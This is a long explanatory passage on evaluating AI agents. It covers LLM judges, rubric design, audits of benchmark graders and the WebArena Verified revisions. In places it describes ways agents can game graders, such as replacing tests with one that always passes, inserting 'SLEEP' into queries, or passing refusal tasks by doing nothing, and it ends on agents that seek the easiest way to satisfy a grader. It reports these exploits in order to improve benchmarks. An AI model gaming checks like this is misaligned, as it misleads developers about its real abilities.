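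*The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a study of machine-generated research ideas, has a similar result. Its judge agreed with 68 percent of individual experts' verdicts on research reports and with the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the true rate for individual verdicts could be from 54 to 80 percent.

Agreement looks much higher when people see the judge's verdict first. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which presents a research agent, five annotators read the judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria from DeepResearch Bench and called 97.5 percent of them reasonable. But someone who finds a 7 reasonable might have given a 5 without seeing it, so this is weak evidence that the annotators would have reached the same verdicts alone.

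Experts can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. The engineer and the accountant may both read the bus report carefully and value different parts of it. Paying for more experts reduces errors from haste or inattention, but it won't settle disagreements over reasonable priorities.

### Length and style

On ResearchRubrics, Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words and Perplexity's about 1,800. Longer reports from the same agent tended to score higher, with a correlation of roughly 0.25 for Gemini and OpenAI. They may score higher because they cover more criteria, rather than because the judge favors length. Sharma and colleagues point out that separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies length while keeping the information the same.

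Length helped less on Mind2Web 2. OpenAI's agent scored 0.54 with an average of 559 words, and Gemini's scored 0.45 with 3,357. The tasks require particular items, so extra material gets no credit, whereas under a broad rubric it may happen to meet one of the criteria.

To isolate the effect of formatting, *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar markup. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models preferred the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two people preferred it 57 percent of the time on average. The order of the answers, a well-known source of bias in older judge models, hardly affected the models' choices.

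That experiment measured overall preference. A judge checking whether a report mentions winter range has less opportunity to reward bullet points, although scoring readability, as DeepResearch Bench does, still leaves plenty of opportunity to do so.

### Does the rubric ask for the right things?

A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward the wrong report if the rubric is flawed. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, therefore checks its rubrics and its judge separately. The rubrics covered 89 percent of what the software's maintainers wanted, weighted by importance, and the judge agreed with people on 93.9 percent of 330 criteria. Documentation is a favourable case because maintainers know what their users need to know.

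Rubrics are less suited to questions that experts still debate. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) discusses a question from an older benchmark about training small language models, either on a larger model's answers or by reinforcement learning. One report focused on learning from a larger model and another on reinforcement learning. The rubric gave the most weight to explaining why learning from a larger model is better, so the first report scored 0.333 higher. Both reports missed the same three other points. An expert on the other side of the debate could have written an equally careful rubric that reversed the result.

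*RubricAtlas* (2026) collects questions from many expert reports and tests how results change when a task uses only the questions from a single report. The leading agent changed on 50 percent of tasks. It also changed on 45 percent when the researchers picked the same number of questions at random, so most of the instability came from having fewer questions rather than from one expert's opinions. Averages over many tasks are more reliable than the result on any one task.

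Writing more criteria by hand is expensive, and several 2026 projects automate it. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) generated 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks from relations between topics on Wikipedia. The best of 16 agents covered 57 percent of them. A low score may mean that an agent missed something important, or that it left out something on Wikipedia that no reader would need. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) instead keeps the criteria that several candidate rubrics share. This should remove eccentric criteria, but it could also remove a point that only one good analyst would think of.

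Criteria also overlap, which gives some qualities unintended extra weight. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), correlations between the five reasoning criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74. The rule for combining the criteria mattered even more for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 38.5 under a strict rule and 50.2 under a relaxed one because 29 of its 70 attempts had a zero on at least one criterion. OpenAI's o3 agent scored about 61 under both rules.

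Supporters of rubrics have a good answer to most of these objections. People who grade a report without a rubric also have priorities, but they don't write them down and may not apply them consistently. A rubric makes the priorities explicit, so a critic can object to one criterion or change a weight and see how the ranking changes. Agreement also seems to be higher on smaller questions, at about 94 percent on DoGBench's criteria against 71 percent on whole reports, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Nobody could have learned from BrowseComp's scores of over 90 percent that agents cite pages that don't support their claims.

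The best objection is that agreement on the small questions doesn't guarantee agreement on the large one. Two people may agree that a report mentions subsidies and winter range but disagree about whether its recommendation is sound. A report gets no credit for a decisive insight that the rubric's author didn't foresee, while a mediocre report that touches on every criterion scores well. ResearchRubrics' judge also works from the task, the report and the criterion without opening the cited pages, so it may give credit for a confident false statement.

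This objection seems right about single reports but weaker for averages over a hundred tasks, because unforeseen insights are unlikely to favour the same agent every time. It is more serious when developers use rubrics as rewards, as in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training then favours reports that mention whatever a rubric is likely to contain, so scores would rise even if the reports were no more useful to the council.

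## Audits from 2025: how often graders are wrong

People found many of the errors described so far by closely examining a single attempt or task. Since 2025, researchers have also measured grader errors systematically. Some ran agents that should have failed and counted how many tasks they passed. Others had people regrade attempts, or had a language model search the tasks and graders for mistakes. Each method can find only certain kinds of errors, which partly explains why the published error rates differ.

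### A checklist for ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues, whose audit supplied the terms outcome validity and task validity, started with 17 agent benchmarks. Leading AI companies had used nearly all of them to present their models. The researchers compiled an Agentic Benchmark Checklist of questions about a benchmark's tasks, its grader and how its designers report results. They then assessed ten of the benchmarks, giving a point for each question a benchmark satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

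Three of the questions apply to graders that compare end states:

- Does the golden outcome cover every end state that a successful agent could reach?
- Does the grader also check parts of the environment that the task should leave alone?
- Is the required end state complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it through trivial or random changes?

In the milk example, the grader should accept two one-litre bottles under the first question and notice an unwanted subscription under the second. The third is a warning against tasks whose correct result is no order at all, because an agent could pass them without opening the shop.

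| Benchmark | Covers every acceptable state | Checks irrelevant state | Hard to reach by trivial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | yes | yes | no |
| WebArena | yes | no | yes |
| OSWorld | yes | no | yes |

τ-bench does well on the second question because it compares the whole database. The graders in WebArena and OSWorld mostly look only at what the task should change.

### The agent that does nothing

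τ-bench fails the third question because its golden database stays unchanged whenever the agent should refuse a request. Besides the 38 percent of airline tasks mentioned earlier, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns an empty reply passes 6 percent of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored about 35 percent on the airline tasks.

The comparison is even worse under pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k attempts. An agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so it scores 38 percent on the airline tasks for any k, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass^4 was 22.5 percent. An agent that sends the customer the entire database scores slightly higher, with 40 percent on airline tasks and 9.6 percent on retail, because a few tasks also require a piece of text that the database contains.

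A grader that checks only the end state can't distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that looked up the ticket, read the policy and refused, because both leave the same database. Designers can at least publish the do-nothing score next to the others so that readers know the baseline. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA came with a result for a trivial agent, the search-engine test.

### Errors in both directions

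Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's scores are 1.4 to 5.2 percent too high. They blame the loose must_include check and the LLM judge, which accepts an empty reply to tasks labelled "N/A" and makes arithmetic mistakes. In one task, the agent had to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The golden answer is 63 minutes, but the judge passed an agent that answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53.

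The audit also criticises WebArena for using this judge without validating it. That seems unfair, since Zhou and colleagues had compared the judge's verdicts with their own, and the audit's detailed table gives WebArena the point for doing so.

In OSWorld, grading errors lowered scores instead of raising them. Some of its browser tasks used live websites, and the graders found information on a page by the names of elements in its code. When the sites changed their layout, addresses or functions, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke. The audit reports that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open model, by 28 points on the Chrome tasks. Since 13 is 28 percent of 46, that is the most any agent could have lost, and UI-TARS would have lost that much only if it could otherwise have passed all 13 tasks. Over all 369 OSWorld tasks, the same loss is 3.5 points.

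The largest errors were in benchmarks for programming and security. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100 percent without doing the work. In CVE-Bench, which some of the auditors had built, agents attack websites. One kind of attack makes the site's database pause, and the grader checked for this by searching the database's log for the command SLEEP. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database didn't pause, and this raised scores by 32.5 percent.

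### What the checklist can't tell

Several checklist questions are about whether the designers took a precaution. τ-bench gets points for verified golden outcomes and solvable tasks because its designers described their manual checks, but Cuadron and colleagues later found errors in roughly 15 of the 50 airline tasks. GAIA gets a point for an environment that doesn't change, although it uses the live web and some of its answers have gone out of date. All three benchmarks in the table get a "yes" for covering every acceptable state, yet XLANG Lab had to repair many OSWorld graders because they rejected acceptable work. A good checklist result is evidence of careful design, but someone still has to check the answers.

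The checklist also asks designers to estimate how much known errors affect their scores. The worked example is BIRD, in which agents translate questions into database queries and about 11.65 percent of the golden queries are wrong. If m is the measured success rate and e the error rate, Zhu and colleagues estimate the true rate as

e + (1 − 2e)m

This puts the leading system's score at about 69 percent, down from a measured 74.9 percent. Allowing for chance as well, they conclude that the system could rank anywhere from 1st to 13th.

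The correction formula for p in the first section raises the score, whereas the audit's formula lowers it. With n and f both at 0.1165, the formula for p gives (0.749 − 0.1165)/(1 − 0.233), or 82 percent. The audit's formula assumes that a pass and a fail are equally likely to be wrong, while the formula for p assumes that the grader is equally likely to misjudge good and bad work.

Neither assumption fits a wrong golden query well. It rejects most correct answers, but accepts a wrong answer only if the agent makes an equivalent mistake. Setting n to 0.1165 and f to zero gives 0.749/0.8835, or 85 percent. The same error rate in the answer key is therefore compatible with true scores from 69 to 85 percent, so a designer who wants to correct a score has to find out whether the errors reject correct answers or accept wrong ones.

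### Reviewing the failures on WebArena-Lite

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, a later study by Gan, He and colleagues (2026), measured only how often the WebArena grader failed attempts that should have passed. It ran GPT-5.5 on 165 of WebArena's tasks and had people review every attempt that the original grader failed. The model could take up to 15 or 25 actions, and a memory module recorded its progress after each one. In two of the four settings, the model also received a written guide to the relevant procedure for most tasks.

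Reviewers changed a fail to a pass only if the state of the site, the screenshots or the agent's answer showed that the agent had done what the user asked. They didn't accept the agent's notes as proof. In the best setting, the agent had recorded 100 percent progress in its notes for seven of the 102 attempts that remained failures.

| Setting | Passed by the grader | Successes after review | Gain in points | Successes the grader missed |
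|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 | 5.45 | 16% |
| 15 actions, guide | 49 | 61 | 7.27 | 20% |
| 25 actions | 43 | 57 | 8.49 | 25% |
| 25 actions, guide | 51 | 63 | 7.27 | 19% |

The last column estimates n, the false-fail rate, which varies with the setting. According to the grader, GPT-5.5 without the guide passed 43 tasks when it had more actions and 49 when it had fewer. After review, the difference was one task. Each setting ran only once per task, so small differences may be chance, but a developer relying on the grader could have concluded that longer attempts were harmful.

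Reviewers accepted answers in an equivalent format, lists in a different order when order didn't matter, and answers with harmless extra text. In other cases, it was harder to tell whether the grader or the agent was at fault. In one attempt, the agent worked out that the drive from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport takes about three hours and 24 minutes, but then issued invalid commands instead of submitting the answer properly. Although it had done the research, a user might reasonably call the attempt a failure because the answer never arrived.

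Gan and colleagues reviewed only failed attempts, so they could find false fails but not false passes. Such a review can only raise a score. Zhu and colleagues looked mainly for false passes in WebArena and concluded that its scores were too high.

Both groups can be right, because WebArena's graders make both kinds of error. They also define errors slightly differently. Zhu and colleagues consider it a flaw that WebArena accepts irrelevant text, while Gan and colleagues allow extra text if it is harmless, which includes a polite sentence around a customer's name but not a list of ten possible names.

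### Comparing graders with experts

To measure both kinds of error, people have to review passes as well as failures. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, did this for 1,302 attempts by four models on five web benchmarks, including WebArena. Six researchers who work on web agents judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The study then compared their labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own rules and of 12 LLM judges. Here are the results for the rules and three of the judges:

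| Grader | Share of its passes that were real | Share of real successes it passed | Passes per 100 real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o, reading the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, reading the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

The rules rejected 44 percent of the real successes, so they understated the agents' performance. The LLM judges missed fewer successes but accepted many more failures, so they overstated it. Replacing a benchmark's rules with one of these judges would have raised every agent's score.

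On WebArena alone, 79 percent of the rules' passes were real, so about one in five was false. In the later study, the grader passed 51 tasks for GPT-5.5's best setting, and reviewers found 12 false fails, which raised the corrected figure to 63. If the same share of passes were false there, about 11 of the 51 would be wrong. The true number of successes would then be around 52, close to the grader's 51, and the corrected figure would be too high. This is only an illustration, because the agents and tasks differ between the two studies, but it shows that correcting only one kind of error can be misleading.

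Expert labels aren't perfect either. A second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3 percent of GPT-4o's WebArena attempts. If a quarter of all attempts in the study succeeded, the successes that the rules missed would make up 11 percent of attempts, about the same share as the annotators disagreed on. Some of the missed successes may therefore be debatable.

Lù and colleagues also asked the experts and LLM judges about side effects. GPT-4o mini was unreliable at spotting these unwanted changes, which an LLM judge could in principle catch without a rule written for each one. When it reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7 percent of the time, and the model missed between a quarter and two thirds of the side effects they had marked. Newer models may well do better than this small model from 2024.

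### Unclear requests in WebVoyager

Better graders can't fix an ambiguous task. An LLM judge usually grades WebVoyager's 643 tasks, which run on 15 live websites. In 2026, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, in *Emergence WebVoyager*, had two people examine every task. One task tells the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, although the task's author only wanted it to find one. Either stopping before payment or completing the booking could count as following the instruction.

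More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. Researchers often replace them with later dates, but not always the same ones. An agent may have to click through a calendar month by month, so the choice of date affects how hard the task is. Other tasks depend on when or where the agent runs, such as a search for locksmiths that are "open now". About 15 percent ask for easily found or well-known facts, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which a model may know without opening a page.

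Akkil and colleagues produced a revised set of 535 tasks, on which annotators agreed 95.9 percent of the time. OpenAI's agent Operator succeeded on 68.6 percent of them, compared with the 87 percent OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. The revision also removed easy tasks, added new ones and required agents to use a specified website, so at least part of this 18-point gap comes from harder tasks rather than grader error.

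### Auditing with a language model

Checking every task manually takes a long time, so researchers have begun to automate the work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to look for conflicts between a task's instruction, golden outcome and grading code. A more thorough version also uses records of agents attempting the task.

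The model has to imagine giving only the instruction to five competent people in the field. If most of them would produce something the grader rejects, the task has a fault. The fault is minor if they could work out the missing requirement with some effort, and major if no amount of expertise would help. In 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, the model found major faults in 25.7 percent and only minor ones in another 15.1 percent. GAIA and WebArena were not among the 168, but several related benchmarks were:

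| Benchmark | Tasks audited | With a major fault | With only minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 100 | 34% | 27% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 16% | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 89 | 6% | 21% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | 4% | 7% |
| τ²-bench, telecom section | 114 | 0% | 4% |

Some of these reported faults are not real. People checked a sample of more than 50 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks, fully confirming 73 percent and finding another 18 percent partly right. If the 73 percent rate also holds for OSWorld-Verified, about 12 percent of its tasks have a major fault, close to the roughly 10 percent with serious errors that Epoch AI found by hand.

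The model also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed 21 problems that could mislead an agent, and the more thorough audit fully identified 14 of them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool, which found 13 of 24 known faults in a set of biology tasks, while the tool by Wang and colleagues found 15. Both tools cost less than a dollar per task, so a benchmark's author can use them to decide which tasks a person should read first.

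Wang and colleagues also recalculated two leaderboards without the tasks that the more thorough audit had flagged. Average scores rose by roughly 10 points on both. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, while one lower-ranked system rose eight places and another fell eight. The systems from 4th to 15th place ended up within one point of each other, so small differences in score could produce large changes in rank.

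The change on Terminal-Bench 2 is more informative. Two of its entries use the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in different scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Original score | Without flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 81.8% | 88.2% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 88.4% |

ForgeCode's seven-point lead came entirely from the flagged tasks. It may be better at guessing requirements that the instructions leave out, which is a useful skill, or its developers may have adapted it to the way these tasks are graded. The scores are consistent with both explanations. When the researchers removed only tasks with major faults, ForgeCode still led by 1.7 points.

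OpenAI stopped evaluating its own models on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It cited unreliable grading as one reason and gave two tasks as examples. Wang and colleagues report that their tool had flagged major faults in both tasks without access to OpenAI's explanation.

### Where the errors come from

Most of the errors these audits found come from the wording of the task, the golden outcome, the comparison rule or the environment. A task's author can usually tell which by having a few careful people do the task.

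| Source of the error | How to recognise it | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | People understand the request differently | "Book" a hotel, meaning only find one | False fails for reasonable readings |
| Golden outcome | People agree with each other but not with the stored answer | Wrong golden queries in BIRD | False fails, and false passes for agents that make the same mistake |
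| Comparison rule | The stored answer is right, but the grader applies it badly | Accepting 53 minutes for 63 | Errors in either direction |
| Environment | A solution that used to pass no longer does | Redesigned websites in OSWorld | Mostly false fails |

The sources can combine. In OSWorld, the websites changed, but the graders broke because they relied on details of the old pages.

The most common source of faults depends on the kind of task. Wang and colleagues attribute 65 percent of the major faults in mathematics benchmarks to the instructions. A program can easily compare two numbers, so the fault is more often in the question. In search benchmarks, which often need a judge or a rubric, 57 percent of faults are in the golden outcome or the comparison. Faults in the environment are rare in plain question sets and more common in agent benchmarks, which depend on more software.

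The do-nothing agent's passing score doesn't fit any row of the table. The customer's request is clear, the golden database is right, the comparison is exact and the environment works. But an agent that does nothing without reading the policy gets the same score as one that understood it. One remedy would be to pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the policy allows, and give credit only for handling both correctly. An agent that does nothing would then score zero on those pairs.

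## 2025 and 2026: rewriting the criteria

After an audit shows that a task is broken, someone has to decide what to change. A wrong golden answer is easy to replace once someone has done the task correctly. A bad comparison rule affects every task that uses it, and clarifying an instruction can change the task itself.

The easiest repair is to keep only the good tasks. WebArena-Lite keeps 165 of WebArena's tasks, and *WebATLAS* (2025), which introduces a web agent with a memory, describes it as a quality-controlled subset. But choosing better tasks doesn't help much if the grader is still faulty. When Gan and colleagues ran their review on WebArena-Lite, the original grader marked 16 to 25 percent of real successes as failures.

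Researchers at ServiceNow, a business software company, presented *WebArena Verified* in December 2025. They reviewed all 812 tasks, corrected golden answers and graders, and clarified vague instructions, but kept the copied websites. They also dropped the two comparison methods that the audits had criticised: searching a reply for a piece of text and asking an LLM judge.

### Task 108 and typed comparison

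Task 108 asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. In the original benchmark, an agent could answer in a sentence. It now has to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields. The quick-start guide to *WebArena Verified* includes a reply with four fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| task_type | RETRIEVE |
| status | SUCCESS |
| retrieved_data | a list of five entries, starting with `{"month": "Jan", "count": 12}` |
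| error_details | null, because the agent had no error to explain |

RETRIEVE means that the agent looked something up. The alternatives are NAVIGATE, for opening a page, and MUTATE, for changing something.

The agent abbreviated two of the months and wrote out the rest. Before comparing anything, the grader converts each value to a standard form for its type, a step called normalisation:

| Agent's reply | After normalisation | Expected value | Match |
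|---|---|---|---|
| Jan, 12 | january, 12.0 | january, 12.0 | yes |
| Feb, 7 | february, 7.0 | february, 7.0 | yes |
| March, 5 | march, 5.0 | march, 5.0 | yes |
| April, 9 | april, 9.0 | april, 9.0 | yes |
| May, 5 | may, 5.0 | may, 5.0 | yes |

The task type and status also match, so the attempt passes with a score of 1.0.

If the agent had reported 15 orders for March, a search for the text "5" would have accepted the answer because "15" contains a 5. A typed comparison would have rejected it because 15 and 5 are different numbers. It would also have rejected the answer of 53 minutes that WebArena's LLM judge accepted in place of 63. A typed comparison returns the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run.

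The program recognises only the formats it was written to handle. The benchmark has rules for common types such as dates, currency, web addresses and coordinates, but a language model might also recognise an unusual format that nobody had listed. ServiceNow's researchers therefore put the format in the instruction. Task 107, which comes from the same template as 108, requires the agent to return a list of objects with "month" and "count" fields, according to ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*. No shop owner would ask for the figures this way, but current models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON, so the requirement shouldn't lower their scores much.

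### When a clearer question is a different question

ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* explains that the revised task about the "full address" of airports near Niagara Falls asks for each airport's name, state and zip code, so agents no longer have to guess whether to include the county. One agent had earlier given a long address for Buffalo's airport only. Better formatting would not have fixed that answer, because it left out Niagara Falls International, which the reply in the revised format includes.

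For other instructions, specifying a format was not enough, so the task itself changed. One template asked for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences from its reviews. The new version asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer.

A program can check the new answer exactly, but an agent can now find it by filtering the reviews by stars, without understanding them. The old question tested whether an agent could recognise a criticism, which a star rating doesn't reliably indicate. A three-star review may contain the most useful criticism of the product, and a one-star review may only complain that the parcel came late.

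This tradeoff seems reasonable for a benchmark that mainly tests the use of websites, but it would be a bad one for a research benchmark, where most of the work is judging what matters in a text.

### Status codes instead of "N/A"

The original benchmark accepted "N/A" for every infeasible task, so an agent could earn points by giving up at once. The revised version requires a specific status, which ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* illustrates with examples:

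| Status | Example |
|---|---|
| NOT_FOUND_ERROR | There are no invoices for the period |
| PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR | The user lacks the admin role needed to delete a project |
| ACTION_NOT_ALLOWED_ERROR | The user's role can't open the billing page directly |

Other codes cover invalid data and unknown errors. The status must match exactly, and the grader ignores any explanation the agent adds.

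ServiceNow estimates that with M possible status codes, a guess is right about one time in M, but this assumes that agents guess at random. If 24 of WebArena's 36 infeasible tasks called for NOT_FOUND_ERROR, an agent that always gave that code would pass 3.0 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.4 percent for one that always answered "N/A" under the old rule. This is a smaller improvement than the estimate suggests.

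The codes could also create false fails. The second and third examples in the table both involve a user whose role doesn't permit something, so an agent that investigates and correctly concludes that the task is impossible could easily choose the wrong code. It would then get no more credit than an agent that never investigated.

### Recorded requests as evidence

When an agent clicks a link or submits a form, the browser sends a request to the website's server. The revised benchmark records these requests in a HAR file, a standard log of a browser's network traffic. For tasks that open a page or change something, the grader searches this log for the request that a successful agent should have made.

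ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* gives the example of a sales report for February 2023. The check looks roughly like this:

```
address:   /reports/sales
from:      02/01/2023
to:        02/28/2023
ignore:    session_id, timestamp
```

The grader compares the dates as dates and ignores the two values that change from one visit to the next. Viewing a report may not change the database, so comparing end states could miss it. The log records the request for the report, so redesigning the page doesn't break the check unless the request changes too.

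The main benefit is that researchers can regrade an attempt after shutting down the websites. If someone finds an error in a grader, any developer who kept the logs can recalculate their scores without rerunning the agent.

Checking the agent's reply together with the log also catches errors that either check alone would miss. An agent that ends on the right page by accident no longer passes, because it must also report success and give the right task type.

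Still, a request is weaker evidence than the contents of the database. It shows what the agent asked the server to do, and the response code shows whether the server reported an error. But many websites respond to a rejected form with an ordinary page containing an error message, and the check can't read the page's text. For tasks that change something on the site, the paper describes verifying the site's internal state, whereas the release documentation describes checking the log.

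The check can also require that the agent came from a particular page, for instance that it reached the checkout from the basket. An agent that typed in the checkout's address would then fail, so a task that uses this option partly returns to Mind2Web's approach of prescribing the route.

The documented check can still miss unwanted changes. It accepts either the latest request or any request that matches, so an agent that posts a question on ten wrong boards as well as the right one could pass. The log now records those ten posts, though, so anyone could later write a rule against them and apply it to old attempts.

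### How much the revision helped

The revision reduced false fails by about 11 percent for the paper's one baseline agent. This could mean 11 percent of the errors or 11 percentage points. In Gan and colleagues' best setting, the old grader missed 19 percent of real successes. Removing 11 percent of those errors would leave a rate of 17 percent, while a cut of 11 points would leave 8 percent. The result also does not cover false passes, which much of the new reply format is meant to prevent.

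The paper also averages scores by template. If an agent passes all five tasks from one template and fails the only task from another, it passes 83 percent of the tasks but averages 50 percent across the two templates. The template average is fairer if the five tasks are near copies of one another.

*WebArena Verified* also has a subset of difficult tasks, "WebArena Verified Hard", for developers who want a cheaper test, but its size has changed. The subset has 137 tasks in the paper, 83 percent fewer than the full benchmark, and 258 on the release page, 68 percent fewer. For an agent that passes about half of the tasks, chance can move the score by about 8 points either way with 137 tasks and 6 points with 258. A result on the subset therefore needs to be reported with the number of tasks.

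### Agents without a browser, and a missing encyclopedia

Searching a browser's log only works if the agent uses a browser. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, tested an agent that writes a program to do the task through the websites' APIs. An API call is also a network request, but its address and fields differ from those of the request that a form sends. The agent could therefore create the right post without sending a request that the grader recognises.

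Chow and colleagues therefore kept the revised instructions and brought back WebArena's older checks on answers and site state, which work for any agent because they don't depend on the steps it took. For tasks that ask the agent to reach a page, the researchers visited the page themselves, found text that appears only there, and required that text in the agent's answer.

They ended up with 581 usable tasks, down from 812, partly because they used only four of the sites. They also excluded tasks with vague instructions, which the audit was supposed to have fixed, and corrected some of the golden answers again. They had to leave out tasks such as drafting a message without sending it, because an unsent draft leaves nothing to check.

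The study's agent completed 81.9 percent of the 581 tasks using Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the agents in the study faced the same checks, so comparing them is fair. The 81.9 percent can't be compared with the 75.7 percent that another agent reached on the original WebArena.

A frozen benchmark is reproducible only as long as somebody hosts its files. *Web$hell* (2026), a study of a common interface for web agents, tested 789 of the 812 tasks because its researchers couldn't download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need. The effect on scores is small. An agent that passed 70 percent of the 789 tasks could have scored anywhere from 68.0 to 70.9 percent on all 812.

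### Which version of the test?

Other researchers have kept using the original WebArena, often with changes. *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability, left out the map site because of setup problems. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, added a panel of LLM judges. *Secure-CUA* (2026), on protecting agents from untrusted content, used a sample of single-site tasks.

| Study | Tasks | How it graded them |
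|---|---|---|
| *WAREX* | 660 | WebArena's original checks |
| *Surfer 2* | 812 | Page address, page content, and a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges |
| *Secure-CUA* | 400 | WebArena's original checks |
| *Web$hell* | 789 | The revised checks |
| Chow and colleagues | 581 | Revised instructions, older checks on answers and site state |

These choices are all defensible, but they make comparing the five scores nearly meaningless. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) adopted the revised benchmark partly because its data is under version control.

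Each task in the revision has a revision number, which goes up when the task changes. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results*, every result also includes the benchmark's version number and two checksums, one for the grader's code and one for the file of tasks. Like the invoice hashes described earlier, a checksum changes if even one character is edited.

If two scores for the same agent differ, a developer can use these numbers to find out why:

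| What has changed | What to do before comparing |
|---|---|
| Only the grader or a golden answer | Grade the saved attempts again |
| The instruction | Run the agent again, since it answered a different question |
| Nothing | Look for the cause in the agent or in chance |

OSWorld and τ-bench also changed their tasks after release, and their older scores often don't come with enough information to do this.

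In February 2026, ServiceNow released new copies of the websites, up to 92 percent smaller than the originals, and it has also fixed known faults in several sites. The result file has no field for the copy that the agent used, so a repair to a website could raise a score without changing either checksum.

The format of the agent's reply has also changed. The first field is named "action" in earlier documentation and "task_type" in the current guide, where it is required. An agent built for the earlier format could fail under the new one even if it performs the task just as well.

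### REAL: websites built to be checked

Rewriting WebArena's checks was difficult partly because its websites run on software that was not designed for testing agents. REAL, a benchmark from 2025, avoids this problem by using purpose-built imitations of 11 popular sites, such as "Omnizon" for Amazon and "Udriver" for Uber. The copies behave the same way every time, and developers can use them over the internet without installing anything.

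*Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) uses REAL to test an agent that learns from earlier attempts, and describes two kinds of criterion for REAL's 112 tasks. A program checks the site's state if the task is to change something, and a language model grades the answer with a rubric if the task is to find information. REAL therefore keeps the LLM judge that ServiceNow's researchers removed, but uses it only for answers, not actions.

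*WAREX* used REAL's language-model grader instead of the hard-coded state check, judging the grader more accurate. Benchmark developers can easily read the state of a website they built, but whoever writes a check still has to anticipate which states a successful agent might leave it in.

### WebArena-Pro: actions as well as outcomes

*WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 sites and resets every site before each task, so an agent's mistake in one task can't affect the next. Each task has its own template, which avoids the near-duplicate tasks in WebArena.

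Its criteria cover what the agent did as well as what it achieved. In one task, the agent has to read a team's chat and write a file about a client meeting that has moved:

| Criterion | Kind |
|---|---|
| The agent viewed the chat history | action |
| It typed the required name for a new file | action |
| The file says the meeting has moved to next Thursday | outcome |
| A file with the required name exists | outcome |

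The first criterion is useful because an agent that guessed the new date without opening the chat would fail, even if it guessed right. A similar rule for τ-bench could require an agent to look up the booking before refusing a change, so that the agent that does nothing would no longer pass those tasks.

The second criterion is harder to defend. An agent might reach a correct outcome by copying and renaming an old file, or by uploading one that already has the right name. A strict grader would still fail either attempt, because a task succeeds only if every criterion passes.

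The benchmark makes this less strict by using a sequence of graders. Where the expected result is unambiguous, such as an exact name, a program alone grades it. For other criteria, a program first checks the site's data or the answer. If this check fails, a second program searches for patterns in the pages visited and the actions taken. If that also fails, an LLM judge reads the record and decides.

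A later grader can therefore overturn a fail but not a pass. If the three graders wrongly reject good work 30, 30 and 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three reject it in only 0.9 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1). But if they wrongly accept bad work 1, 5 and 10 percent of the time, at least one accepts it in 15 percent of cases. These rates are invented, and real graders would often make the same mistake, but the sequence clearly protects agents with unusual solutions while allowing more false passes on individual criteria.

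Some criteria depend on others, and an agent that fails one also fails those that depend on it. This affects only partial credit, since a single failure already means the task doesn't count as a success.

*WebArena-Pro*'s scores also show why versions matter. An earlier abstract reported 37.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best result at the time. In the November 2026 paper, that model scores no higher than 30.3 percent in any set-up with the benchmark's standard agent. With 300 tasks, the gap is just small enough to be chance, but a change to the tasks, the graders or the agent could also explain it.

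### When the agent wants the score

All of these repairs work best when agents try to do the task and sometimes fail. If an agent instead looks for the easiest way to satisfy the grader, its false passes are no longer accidents, and a false-pass rate measured on agents that try to do the task is a poor guide to how often it will pass falsely.

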